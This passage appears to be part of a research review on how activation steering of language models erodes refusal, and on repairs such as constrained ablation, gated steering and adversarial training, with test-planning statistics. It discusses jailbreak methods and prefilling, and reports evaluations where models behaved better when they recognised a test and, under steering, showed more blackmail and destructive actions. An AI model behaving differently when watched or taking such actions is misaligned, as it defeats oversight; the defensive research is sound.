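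These openings may never have been refusals. A sentence such as "this is for education only" sounds responsible, but it normally comes before an answer. If these openings weren't refusals, the first few words still determine whether the model refuses, and researchers need only classify them by what usually follows rather than by their tone.

The model may instead begin to refuse, then switch to answering partway through. When Lyu and colleagues inserted a short harmful phrase into a refusal, models often continued with harmful content, even many tokens into the refusal. Steering inserts no such phrase, but it usually acts on every token of the response, so it has many chances to cause a switch. If steering raised the chance of switching at each token from 0.1% to 1%, the chance of switching within 50 tokens would rise from 5% to 39%. The divergence at each token would be only about 0.007,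 hardly visible next to an early peak of 0.37. Low, flat divergence after the first few tokens therefore doesn't prove that steering is harmless there.

It's unclear how common either pattern is in steered models. Researchers could begin to find out by measuring the divergence along refusals and disclaimers, instead of along answers that are harmful from the first word.

### Separating cause from correlation

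Prefilling experiments show that changing the opening of a response can cause a harmful answer, but they don't show that steering works this way, because steering usually changes the prompt's activations as well. The plots, divergence curves and example answers only show changes that accompany the loss of refusal.

The most useful experiment would steer one part of the text at a time. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) did this for models that fill in a whole answer over many passes instead of writing from left to right. Steering only the prompt produced most of the effect, and steering only the answer did almost nothing. For an ordinary chat model, researchers could steer only the prompt, only the first ten tokens of the answer, or only the tokens after that. If the opening determines whether the model refuses, steering only the later tokens should cause few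 harmful answers. Many harmful answers would mean that steering also weakens refusal after the opening.

Researchers could test the effect of an answer's opening by swapping openings between a steered and an unsteered model. The steered model would write the first ten tokens and the unsteered model would finish the answer, then they would switch roles. If the unsteered model finished the steered openings with harmful content about as often as the steered model did, the opening would be enough to explain the harmful answers.

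The harmfulness signal is hard to interpret once the answer has begun. *From Shallow to Deep* (2026) reports that a classifier trained at the start of the answer does little better than chance after an affirmative opening. But Chua and colleagues found a strong signal during many harmful answers, using directions taken from the answers themselves. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) also found a clear signal deep into an answer, after inserting the formatting tokens that normally precede an answer. The signal may persist in a form that the first classifier can't detect. Kwon found that the harmless opening "Here's a fun fact:" lowered the harmfulness score even more than "Sure, here is" did, so the score partly reflects the words at that position.

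The threshold model needs its own test because it can fit almost any pattern of attack results unless researchers measure the margins first. They could estimate each request's margin in the unsteered model, then raise the steering strength until the model answers. A request with twice the margin should need about twice the strength. If the margins don't predict which requests the model answers first as the strength rises, a single threshold is the wrong explanation.

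## Removing the safety cost from a steering vector

Removing the refusal direction from a steering vector leaves most of the damage to safety in place, so Li and Kasneci used an optimizer to search for a better direction to remove. Their method, constrained ablation, brought the average attack success rate (ASR) under steering to about the unsteered level or below in all three models they tested, and it mostly kept the intended effect of steering. But they tested it only on difference-in-means vectors, and nobody seems to have tried it on random directions or SAE features.

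### How constrained ablation works

The method starts with a finished steering vector v and a random direction b of length one. It removes b from v and stretches the result back to v's original length:

w = v − (v · b) b

v* = w × (length of v) / (length of w)

Training adjusts only b and leaves the model's weights alone. The goal is to

minimize L_safety, subject to L_effect ≤ ε_e and L_false ≤ ε_f

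The safety loss, L_safety, measures how much steering weakens refusal of harmful prompts. The optimizer needs a quantity that changes smoothly with b, so it can't simply count refusals. Li and Kasneci instead listed 10 to 17 tokens that are common in each model's refusals, such as "cannot", and compared their probabilities with and without steering:

D_R(p‖q) = Σ p(s) ln[p(s)/q(s)]

The sum covers only the refusal tokens, where p is a token's probability without steering and q is its probability with steering. If steering lowers the probability of "cannot" from 0.8 to 0.4, that token adds 0.55 to the loss. If steering raises it to 0.9, the token subtracts 0.09. Because the loss can be negative, minimizing it favors making the model refuse more than it did before steering.

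The safety loss covers only the first four tokens of the answer, which are usually enough to tell whether these models will refuse. A model that reasons in writing before it answers would probably need a different version of the loss.

The effect loss, L_effect, is the full KL divergence between the model's predictions with the repaired vector and with the original one, on prompts that bring out the trait. It is small if the model writes nearly the same things with either vector. The false refusal loss, L_false, also uses the refusal tokens, but on harmless prompts that sound harmful. It rises when the repaired vector makes the model more likely to refuse these prompts than it was without steering. Li and Kasneci set its limit, ε_f, to zero.

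To handle the two limits, they add them to the objective with adjustable weights, called multipliers:

L = L_safety + λ_e(L_effect − ε_e) + λ_f(L_false − ε_f)

After each training step, each multiplier changes according to how far its loss is from its limit:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(loss − limit))

For Qwen2.5-7B, λ_e starts at 0.4, η is 0.25 and the limit ε_e is 0.003. If the effect loss is 0.043, it exceeds the limit by 0.04, so λ_e rises to 0.41 and the next step gives slightly more weight to keeping the effect. When the loss is below the limit, λ_e falls and safety gets relatively more weight. This procedure doesn't guarantee the best possible b or that both limits hold exactly, but Li and Kasneci report that the solutions came close to meeting them.

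The training used 1,844 harmful prompts, either plain or in one of three jailbreak templates. Repairing one vector took about 90 minutes on one GPU for the 7B and 8B models and 120 minutes for the 14B model. Panickssery and colleagues needed less than five minutes to make a CAA vector for a 7B model, so the repair uses up much of the compute that steering saves.

### Attack success after the repair

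Li and Kasneci tested vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness on plain requests and six kinds of jailbreak. The table gives the average ASR at a multiplier of 1, with the highest rate for any combination of trait and attack in parentheses:

| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Refusal direction removed | Constrained ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% (43.5%) | 35.0% (63.5%) | 33.6% (61.4%) | 15.7% (29.5%) |
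| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% (20.6%) | 26.8% (59.5%) | 18.8% (35.9%) | 7.5% (20.3%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% (4.7%) | 12.5% (51.2%) | 10.8% (51.4%) | 2.3% (8.3%) |

The highest ASR in Qwen2.5-7B was 43.5% without steering and 63.5% with it, a rise of 20 points. The paper describes the worst case as an increase of more than 63%, but 63.5% is the ASR under steering.

The repair also worked against three jailbreaks that were not used in training, GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR. In Qwen2.5-14B, the original vectors raised AutoDAN's success rate by an average of 36.7 points, while the repaired ones raised it by 2.5. The repair also helped when the researchers subtracted a vector. Subtracting the original power-seeking vector from Llama raised the success rate of refusal suppression by 18.4 points, while subtracting the repaired version lowered it by 2.7.

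Li and Kasneci's claim that the repaired vectors never raised the ASR by more than five points, even at a multiplier of 1.5, holds only for averages over the three traits. At 1.5, the repaired corrigibility vector raised Llama's ASR by 12.5 points under prefix injection, 10.8 under refusal suppression and 7.1 on plain requests. The original vector had raised these rates by 47.2, 47.7 and 43.7 points, so the repair still removed most of the increase.

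### Keeping the effect and avoiding false refusals

On average, the repaired vectors kept most or all of their effect on the trait. Li and Kasneci had GPT-4o score how strongly each answer showed the trait, from 0 to 10, and compared the change in score for the repaired and original vectors. The repaired vectors had 105% of the original effect in Qwen2.5-7B, 113% in Llama and 88% in Qwen2.5-14B. In Qwen2.5-14B, the effect fell to about 75% when the researchers added the vector rather than subtracting it.

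The researchers suggest that effects exceed 100% because the harmful part of the vector was partly working against the trait. Rescaling may be a simpler explanation. In the earlier toy example, the steering vector was (0, −0.6, 0.8), and the third number tracked Portuguese. Setting the second number to zero leaves (0, 0, 0.8), and restoring the original length gives (0, 0, 1), so the push towards Portuguese grows by a quarter.

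A tighter limit on the effect loss might preserve more of the steering effect in Qwen2.5-14B. With ε_e at 0.001, the repaired power-seeking vector kept 93% of the original effect, and the ASR was still 2.7 points below the unsteered rate. At 0.01, it kept only 40%, and the ASR was 4.0 points below. The 1.3-point difference in ASR may be noise, since the paper also reports two different increases for the original vector in this setting, 9.9 points in this test and an average of 12.8 points in the results for individual attacks.

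The repair caused few false refusals. On ordinary instructions, it raised the false refusal rate by at most half a point over the original vector. On XSTest, the repaired vectors raised the rate by at most 3.2 points over the unsteered model.

Adding the original vectors had lowered Llama's false refusal rate on XSTest by 2.4 to 5.6 points, but the repair removed most of this benefit. A developer who liked the steered model partly because it refused fewer harmless requests might notice the difference.

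Most scores on tests of knowledge, math and instruction following also stayed within a few points of those with the original vector. The largest additional loss was 5.2 points on instruction following, when the researchers subtracted the self-awareness vector from Qwen2.5-7B.

### What the two limits prevent

To see whether both limits were necessary, Li and Kasneci dropped them in turn while repairing Llama's corrigibility vector. All figures are changes from the unsteered model:

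| Version | ASR | Corrigibility score | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vector | +18.4 points | +1.68 | −1.8 points |
| Constrained ablation | +1.6 points | +1.75 | −1.8 points |
| No limit on false refusals | +0.2 points | +1.50 | +13.2 points |
| No limit on lost effect | −0.7 points | −1.34 | +9.8 points |
| Neither limit | −0.7 points | −4.15 | +50.4 points |

Dropping both limits lowered the ASR by only 2.3 points more than the full method did, but it made the model refuse about half of the harmless requests. Choosing a vector by ASR alone would have selected this one, even though it was the worst in the table.

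The researchers also tried removing more than one direction. For the power-seeking vector in Qwen2.5-7B, removing one direction lowered the ASR to 6.8 points below the unsteered rate and kept the full steering effect. Removing two lowered it to 8.7 points below but cut the effect by more than half. Removing eight lowered it to 6.0 points below and kept 86% of the effect. Since one direction can always do as well as several, these differences only reflect how well the optimizer searched.

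### Are safety and the intended effect separable?

Li and Kasneci conclude that a steering vector reduces safety largely because of a part that they can remove without losing the intended steering effect. Their results are good evidence that a better vector exists, but weaker evidence that the original vector consists of a harmful part and a useful part.

The problem is that constrained ablation can add components to a vector as well as remove them. Suppose v = (1, 0), where the first number measures the trait and the second measures refusal, so v has no refusal component. Removing the direction b = (0.6, −0.8) leaves (0.64, 0.48), and rescaling gives (0.8, 0.6), which pushes strongly towards refusal. In general, removing one direction and rescaling can turn v into any vector of the same length less than 90 degrees away from it.

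This may be what happened when the researchers removed both limits and a corrigibility vector made the model refuse half of the harmless requests. It could also help explain why the repaired vectors made both Qwen models safer than they were without steering, which we wouldn't expect from just removing a harmful part.

But a simple push towards refusal can't be the whole explanation. Such a push would make the model less safe when a developer subtracts the vector, but the repaired vectors lowered the average ASR in the Qwen models whether the researchers added or subtracted them. Training with both positive and negative multipliers probably helped prevent the method from learning only a push towards refusal. Measuring the angle between each original vector and its repaired version would show how much the method changed the vector's direction.

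The distinction may not matter much to a developer, because a vector with the same effect and less damage is useful however the optimizer found it. It matters more for predicting whether the method will work elsewhere. If every vector has a small harmful part that can be removed, the method should work widely. If the optimizer has to find a new vector that balances the trait against refusal, the method may fail when the trait and refusal conflict, as they probably would for a vector that makes a model more compliant.

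The appendix has results for three more vectors, all in Qwen2.5-7B at a multiplier of 1:

| Vector | Change in average ASR, original | Change in average ASR, repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | +10.6 points | −5.5 points |
| Preference for quick rewards | +4.2 points | −12.0 points |
| Conciseness | +8.0 points | −12.3 points |

Conciseness is the most encouraging case because it is a practical goal with little connection to refusal, and the repaired vector shortened answers as much as the original did. The sycophancy result is weaker evidence that the repair preserves a vector's effect, because the original vector raised the sycophancy score by only 0.05 on the ten-point scale.

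Li and Kasneci also tested whether a developer could skip the optimization for new vectors. They averaged the directions they had learned for the three main traits and removed this average from the sycophancy vector. This reduced the increase in ASR by about half, from 10.6 points to 4.7, so a full repair still requires a separate optimization for each vector.

The largest model in these tests had 14 billion parameters, and none was a reasoning model. Random directions and SAE features would be an especially useful test, because they can break refusal while barely overlapping with the refusal direction. The method doesn't require knowing the refusal direction, so it might work on them. Random directions have no intended effect, so researchers would need the SAE features to check whether the repair preserves one. For example, they could check whether the feature for Portuguese still makes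 the model switch language after the repair.

A much faster repair might also be possible. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to remove the parts of a steering vector to which the model's output is most sensitive. The method finds the 15 directions in which a loss on the first generated token curves most sharply as the vector changes, then subtracts the vector's components along them. Those components typically make up only 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length, and finding the directions takes about 40 seconds per layer. Azizi and colleagues applied the method to vectors for strengthening refusal and to the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues, and also ran a jailbreaking experiment. But tests on refusal vectors can't show whether the method protects refusal when a developer steers towards something else.

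### Building refusal into the vector

Xiong and colleagues tried to avoid the damage when making the vector instead of repairing it afterwards. For a safer version of their compliance vector, called STEER-BIND, they used 50 harmless instructions with helpful responses and 50 harmful prompts with refusals. They tested it on Llama-3-8B:

| Measure | Unsteered | Compliance vector | STEER-BIND |
|---|---|---|---|
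| ASR, plain requests | 4% | 36% | 5% |
| ASR, CoP jailbreak | 73% | 93% | 76% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 2% | 0% | 1% |

STEER-BIND avoided nearly all the damage on plain requests and most of it under CoP. However, a vector that did nothing would have scored 4%, 73% and 2%, almost the same as STEER-BIND. Llama-3-8B rarely refuses harmless requests, so this test can't measure whether STEER-BIND still makes a model more helpful. Gemma-7B, which refused far more of them, would have been a better model to test.

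The vector may also be weak. Steering adds the same vector to every prompt, so it can't directly make the model answer harmless requests and refuse harmful ones. The harmless examples push the vector towards answering and the harmful ones push it towards refusing, so the two may largely cancel out. Xiong and colleagues call the study preliminary. Goyal and Daumé tried a similar idea with several other methods and found little protection against jailbreaks.

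### Steering only when a condition is met

A developer could also leave the vector alone and switch it off for harmful requests:

h′ = h + gαv

The gate g is 1 for prompts that seem harmless and 0 for prompts that seem harmful. A steering vector for JSON output would still format ordinary answers, but a request for malware would go to the unsteered model, whose refusal behavior is intact.

Researchers have mostly built such gates to turn safety steering on when it is needed. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes several methods, including conditional activation steering, that decide when or how strongly to push a model towards refusal. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) varies the steering strength continuously and steers strongly only when it detects undesired content. Its tests cover toxicity and general performance. There seems to be no published test of a gate that turns off a vector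 with a harmless purpose when a request is harmful.

Such a gate would only be as good as its detector. Suppose steering raises the rate of harmful answers from 2% to 20%, as the JSON vector did for plain requests in Llama-3-8B, and the gate catches 70% of harmful requests. If the requests it misses are typical, the rate will be

0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 20% = 7.4%

The harmful requests that a gate misses will probably be atypical. A jailbreak can make the model's activations for a harmful request resemble those for a harmless one, so a gate that reads activations may fail on the requests that steering makes most dangerous. A separate classifier that reads the prompt wouldn't depend on those activations, but it would require more computation and could also misclassify some jailbreaks.

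Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, use a matrix Δ instead of a gate, and calculate the steering vector from the current activation:

h′ = h + λΔh

They choose Δ so that Δh is close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal direction for harmful ones. The first condition is possible because harmless activations don't use every direction equally. If the third number in every harmless activation were zero, for example, a matrix that used only that number would return zero for all of them.

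A developer could protect refusal from a harmless vector by reversing the conditions, so that Δh is zero for harmful prompts and equals the JSON vector for harmless ones. This would avoid a hard cutoff, but jailbreaks that resemble harmless prompts would still receive most of the vector.

### Training the model to withstand steering

The remaining approach changes the model rather than the vector. Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, proposed an early version called KL-then-steer. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with randomly chosen steering vectors switched on, and penalized it for giving different answers from the original, unsteered model:

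minimize the average of D(steered new model ‖ unsteered original model)

Here D is the KL divergence, and the average covers many vectors and 200,000 ordinary conversations. The model learns to behave normally on everyday prompts despite the added vector. Training took about 12 hours on one GPU.

The researchers wanted to steer the model towards harmlessness without making it less useful, so they measured jailbreaks only under harmlessness steering. They also steered the model away from sycophancy, but didn't check whether it still refused harmful requests. They chose many of their training vectors because steering with those concepts had jailbroken the model in early tests. These were mostly "bad" concepts such as crime and anger, so those jailbreaks don't show that vectors for harmless concepts break refusal.

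KL-then-steer probably wouldn't solve the problem in its original form. Stickland and colleagues trained the model on ordinary prompts and found that steering still had a strong effect on jailbreak prompts. That effect is desirable if the vector makes the model safer, but a JSON or personality vector weakens safety on those same prompts. A developer could instead train the model to ignore steering on harmful prompts and respond to it normally on harmless ones.

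*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) removes the refusal direction from the model's activations during training and teaches the model to refuse harmful prompts anyway, on the grounds that this removal is close to the worst change an attacker could make. This should help against trait vectors to the extent that they weaken refusal by opposing that direction. But overlap with the refusal direction explains only a minority of the damage from trait vectors and almost none of the damage from random vectors, so protecting against this one change may not be enough.

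Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to accidental damage in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*. They added random noise to the model's activations while it wrote its answer, with the noise scaled to the same length as the activation. They tested each intermediate layer in turn on 100 harmful requests. At the most vulnerable layer, the noise made Llama-3.1-8B answer 41% of the requests harmfully and Qwen2.5-7B 45%.

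These rates are about ten times higher than the averages Korznikov and colleagues found for random directions in the same models. But Gu and colleagues used stronger steering, different requests and a different judge, and report the worst layer rather than the middle one. Still, the results suggest that random steering in a bad configuration can be much more dangerous than the 4.6% average implies.

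Gu and colleagues collected 4,862 cases in which a perturbation had broken refusal, then fine-tuned models on some of them while perturbing the most fragile layers. They report that the models became more robust on the remaining cases and kept their general abilities. But the training and test cases came from the same kinds of perturbation, so it is unclear whether the protection extends to steering vectors for traits or JSON output. The fine-tuning would also have to leave those vectors effective, because a model unaffected by any change to its activations cannot be steered.

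## Testing and deploying steered models

Even a repaired vector can leave some damage, so a developer needs to test a steered model before releasing it. But there is little public evidence that companies release steered models at scale. Most documented uses are research tools, demonstrations and developers' own safety tests.

### Where people use steering

Anyone can steer an open model on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models. According to the site's guide, *Steering*, users can pick an SAE feature or upload their own vector, then set its strength with a slider. The site shows the steered and unsteered replies side by side. Other programs can send it up to 240 steering requests an hour, which is enough for experiments but not for a popular product.

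Goodfire suggested in *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* (2024) that a business with ten customer segments could adjust features for each one instead of maintaining ten prompts. But in February 2026 Goodfire added a notice that it had deprecated its SAE demo interface and API, so developers can no longer rely on the service that Korznikov and colleagues used to test the "brand identity" feature.

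Software for running models increasingly supports steering. The standard version of vLLM, a popular program for serving open models, can't change a model's activations. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM plug-in that adds this ability, including on a live server. The plug-in's steering example makes a model follow instructions better, using the same kind of contrast as the JSON vector of Xiong and colleagues. Two of the plug-in's maintainers also worked on that study. The server for llama.cpp, another program for running models, has built-in options for adding and scaling one or more "control vectors", according to its Debian manual page.

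*vLLM-Lens*, a similar plug-in for researchers, can apply a different steering vector to each request. Its developers ran it on models with up to a trillion parameters, but that test used lie-detection probes, not steering. All this software makes it easy for a company to ship a steered model, but it doesn't show how many companies do.

The clearest sign that a leading developer has considered steering in a product came in June 2026, when Anthropic announced hidden safeguards in the original system card for Claude Fable 5. The safeguards targeted requests for help with developing frontier language models. According to the passage quoted by Willison (2026), they would limit the model's effectiveness through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors or a light form of fine-tuning. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic dropped the hidden safeguards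 within 48 hours after heavy criticism, and instead visibly switched such users to another model. The changelog in Anthropic's system card for *Claude Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the company updated the safeguards.

Steering was only one of the methods listed, so it's unclear whether Anthropic ever used it on a customer's answer. Hidden steering would also be hard for outsiders to test, because they wouldn't know which answers came from a steered model.

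### Steering in developers' safety tests

Developers also steer models to check the results of their safety tests. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use, so researchers suppress the directions linked to that recognition and see what changes. The forum essay *Balancing Rigor and Utility* reports that subtracting such a vector in Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised a misalignment score from 0% to 8%. AISTR's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that suppressing similar directions in Claude Mythos Preview made the model cooperate more with human misuse.

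These tests find more harmful compliance under steering. The model may behave worse because it no longer recognizes the test, or because steering has directly damaged its safety behavior. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a similar experiment on GLM-5, an open model, and compared the evaluation vectors with vectors for unrelated subjects, such as the placement of shelves. The unrelated vectors could change the model's rate of blackmail just as much, according to gentic.news. Direct damage is therefore a serious possibility, as the results for random vectors and refusal also suggest.

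According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods in the system card, steering Mythos Preview with vectors for positive emotions made it take more destructive actions, while vectors for negative emotions made it take fewer. This didn't test refusal, but it suggests that steering an assistant towards cheerfulness could make it more destructive.

### Why labels and short tests fail

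As one safety measure for its hosted steering, Goodfire removed features associated with harmful content, according to *Our Approach to Safety*. This would stop a customer from strengthening a feature for malicious behavior, but would miss the features for modal verbs and brand identity, which can break refusal despite their harmless labels.

Trying a few harmful requests isn't much better, because a vector that leaves those refusals intact may break others. Chance alone would also hide many problems. Suppose a vector makes a model answer 2% of harmful requests. The probability that a test with 100 requests produces no harmful answers is

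0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

so the developer would see a perfect result about 13% of the time.

We can also ask how high the true rate could be after a perfect result. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate p at which a perfect result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For n = 100 this gives about 3%, and 3/n is a good approximation for larger tests.

| Requests, with no harmful answers | Upper limit on the true rate | Chance of missing a 2% rate |
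|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 67% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 13% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | Almost zero |

The problem gets worse if a company tests many vectors and keeps the ones that pass. If 50 vectors each make a model comply with 2% of harmful requests, six or seven of them would pass a test of 100 such requests with no harmful answers.

The calculation also assumes that the judge catches every harmful answer. If it misses a fifth of them, the 2% rate looks like 1.6%, and the chance of finding no harmful answers rises from 13% to 20%.

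The test requests must be a fair sample of what people will send. No benchmark really is, and harmful compliance can be far more common in one category, such as fraud, than in the others. Repeating the same 100 requests ten times doesn't solve this, because the test still covers only 100 requests. Repetition does help measure the risk that users will get a harmful answer by trying again. If a request succeeds 5% of the time, someone who sends it 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

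### Forecasting side effects before steering

Ideally, a developer could predict the damage without running the steered model. Ong and colleagues developed a forecasting method to do this and tested it on the same 67 behaviors and three models they used in their similarity study. The behaviors include how strictly the model refuses, whether it detects harmful intent and whether it withholds dangerous details.

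The method needs the steering vector, the model's weights and between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary, unsteered answers, which another model scores for each behavior. The researchers record the activations behind these answers at the steering layer and at a second layer four or five layers later. They then fit two things:

- A matrix W predicts the later activation from the earlier one, so it estimates what becomes of the steering vector on its way through the model.
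- A probe r for each behavior predicts that behavior's score from the later activation.

The forecast for a steering vector v is ⟨Wv, r⟩, where r is the probe for refusal. Suppose v = (1, 0), Wv = (0.5, −0.5), and r = (0, 2). The forecast is 0.5 × 0 + (−0.5) × 2 = −1, so steering should weaken refusal. Comparing v directly with r would have predicted no effect, because their dot product is 0.

Ong and colleagues tested the method on held-out behaviors. Among the tenth of forecasts with the largest predicted effects, the method got the direction of the effect, up or down, right in 68% to 78% of cases, depending on the model. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 50% to 58% of the time.

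This is useful, but not enough to approve a vector. Plain cosine similarity got the direction right for 66% to 75% of the behaviors in its own top tenth, and the new method's advantage of one to four points could be chance. Its advantage was clearer in ranking side effects from most positive to most negative. However, the new method's top tenth contained only about a fifth of the largest real effects, so a developer who checked only those behaviors would miss most of the big changes.

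The forecasts also predict the direction of a change better than its size. How much a behavior changes depends mainly on which behavior it is, and a simple average of past measurements predicted the size better than the forecasting method did. The main results cover only the 37 to 46 behaviors that the probes could recognize reliably, and they don't include a separate accuracy figure for refusal. The prompts contained no jailbreaks, so a forecast that refusal will hold is weak evidence that it will hold against them.

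Forecasting a steering vector's side effects saves little computation when a developer has only one vector to test. Measuring every vector's effect on every behavior took about 128,000 steered answers per model, far more than the forecasting method needs, but measuring one vector's effects takes only 1,920 (20 answers to each of 96 prompts). That's about as many as the forecasting method uses, and it would take roughly three GPU-hours, including scoring, based on the computing times that Ong and colleagues report. Forecasting makes most sense for narrowing down a long list of candidate vectors. Once a developer has chosen one, measuring its effects directly takes little compute and is much more reliable.

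### Harmful output when steering targets something else

Siu and colleagues use their *SteeringSafety* benchmark (formerly SteeringControl) to measure side effects of steering a model to reduce hallucination or bias, including unsafe answers to 858 plain harmful requests. They tested five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

The most worrying result came from Llama-3.1-8B, which became partly jailbroken when the researchers steered it to stop contradicting the documents in its prompt. Goyal and Daumé had steered models towards a similar goal without measuring refusal, so this result provides some of the missing evidence.

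The loss of refusal happened even though Siu and colleagues used conditional steering, with a gate meant to open only for the kind of prompt the vector targets. The gate must have opened for some harmful requests. They hadn't designed it to recognize harm, so a gate designed to do that might work better. In general, conditional steering had fewer side effects than steering every prompt with no safeguards.

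The benchmark's summary score can hide a serious loss of refusal. To get this score, which they call entanglement, the researchers square the change on each untargeted dataset, average the squares and take the square root. If harmful answers rise by 30 points and the other 15 datasets don't change, the score is

√(30² / 16) = 7.5

which looks fairly small. Squaring also removes the sign, so a model that becomes much safer gets the same score as one that becomes much more dangerous. A developer should look at the harmful answers separately.

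The measurement may undercount harmful answers because the models wrote at most 64 tokens, or around 50 words. A steered model that starts with a long disclaimer may not reach the harmful part within that limit.

Siu and colleagues also provide evidence for a quick first check, which is to reject any vector that changes the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. They apply it by default, with a KL divergence limit of 0.1, and total side effects often more than doubled without it. The check can eliminate the most disruptive vectors, but the remaining ones still need a safety test.

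### A test plan

The studies in earlier sections suggest a fairly simple plan. A developer should run these tests on both the steered and unsteered model:

| Test | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| At least 300 plain harmful requests, from many categories | Loss of ordinary refusal |
| The same requests in several jailbreak templates | Loss that appears only under attack |
| An automated attack, such as PAIR | Loss that a persistent attacker can exploit |
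| Harmless requests, including some that sound harmful | Steering that makes the model refuse too much |
| Ordinary tasks with long answers | Incoherent text, which can make a harm rate look low |

Developers need to test the unsteered model too, because many models already answer some harmful requests, especially under attack. Reliably telling a 5% rate from a 2% rate would take about 590 requests per model if each model got different ones. Giving both models the same requests reduces the number needed. For example, the steered model might answer six requests that the original refused and refuse none that the original answered. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all six would go the same way only about 3% of the time.

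Developers should test what users will get, with the same vector, layer, strength, system prompt, sampling settings and software. Developers using Ko and colleagues' plug-in work out what to steer outside vLLM and then load the vector into it, so they should run the final test on the vLLM server. Neuronpedia lets users choose whether to steer special formatting tokens, and two programs that handle these tokens differently could produce different refusal rates with the same vector.

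It's also important to set aside some harmful requests that are used only in the final test. If a developer tries ten steering strengths on the same 100 requests and picks the best, part of the apparent safety will be luck. Deciding in advance how large an increase in compliance with harmful requests is acceptable makes it less tempting to excuse a bad result.

A steered model needs retesting after any later change, including an update to the model itself. A steering strength that works in one model may be far too high in another. Ong and colleagues looked for the strongest steering that kept the text fluent. In Gemma-3-4B, the limit was between 0.8% and 6% of the average activation length, depending on the vector, while in Qwen2.5-7B it was between 30% and 80%.

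If customers can choose the steering strength with a slider, the developer needs to test several points along the range, because harmful answers can peak in the middle. Ten vectors also make 45 pairs, or 405 settings if each vector has three strengths. The flexibility that Goodfire advertised therefore carries some safety risk, since nobody can test every setting. A company could avoid most of this testing by offering a few fixed combinations.

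### How much risk steering adds

Which published rates matter depends on who controls the vector. If a developer picks a vector for some practical purpose and attackers can only send prompts, the average rates are a reasonable starting point. If customers can choose their own vectors, some will search for harmful ones, and the worst cases matter more. In Llama-3.1-8B, the worst SAE feature led to harmful answers more than seven times as often as the average one.

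Filters on prompts and answers would probably catch many of the additional harmful answers. For example, the JSON vector raised the rate of harmful answers in Llama-3-8B from 2% to 20%. If a filter blocks 90% of them, users will receive harmful answers 2% of the time with steering, which is still ten times the 0.2% they would receive without it.

A filter may also work less well on a steered model, because the model's answers can include disclaimers, be framed as fiction or have an unusual format. Goodfire stated that it filtered inputs and outputs, yet Korznikov and colleagues got scam and blackmail messages from its public interface. It isn't clear which filters were active, and there seems to be no published study of steered models behind realistic filters.

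The harm also depends on what the model can do. A scam email from an 8B model adds little to what people can already get from open models with no refusal training. Loss of refusal would matter far more in a model that can find serious security flaws, even if that model complied with a smaller share of harmful requests.

Developers should compare steering with other ways of getting the same behavior, such as prompting, which is often but not always safer. In the Big Five study, which has the most direct comparison of the two, steering Llama-3.1-8B was far more dangerous than using a system prompt for the conscientious and agreeable persona, but safer for high neuroticism.

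There is no equally direct comparison with fine-tuning. In the 7B Llama 2 model, fine-tuning on ordinary instructions raised the rate of harmful answers by about 16 percentage points, and steering towards JSON raised it by about 11.5. But the two studies used different requests and judges, and the changes to the model had different goals, so the results don't show which method is safer. Steering is easier to undo if a developer discovers a problem after release.

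A fair comparison would use prompting, fine-tuning and steering to produce the same harmless behavior, such as reliable JSON output, in one model. Researchers would adjust the three methods until they worked equally well, then count the harmful answers each produced to the same requests, with and without jailbreaks. Until someone does this, a developer who can get the desired behavior with a prompt has good reason to try that first, and to test the prompted model on both kinds of request.
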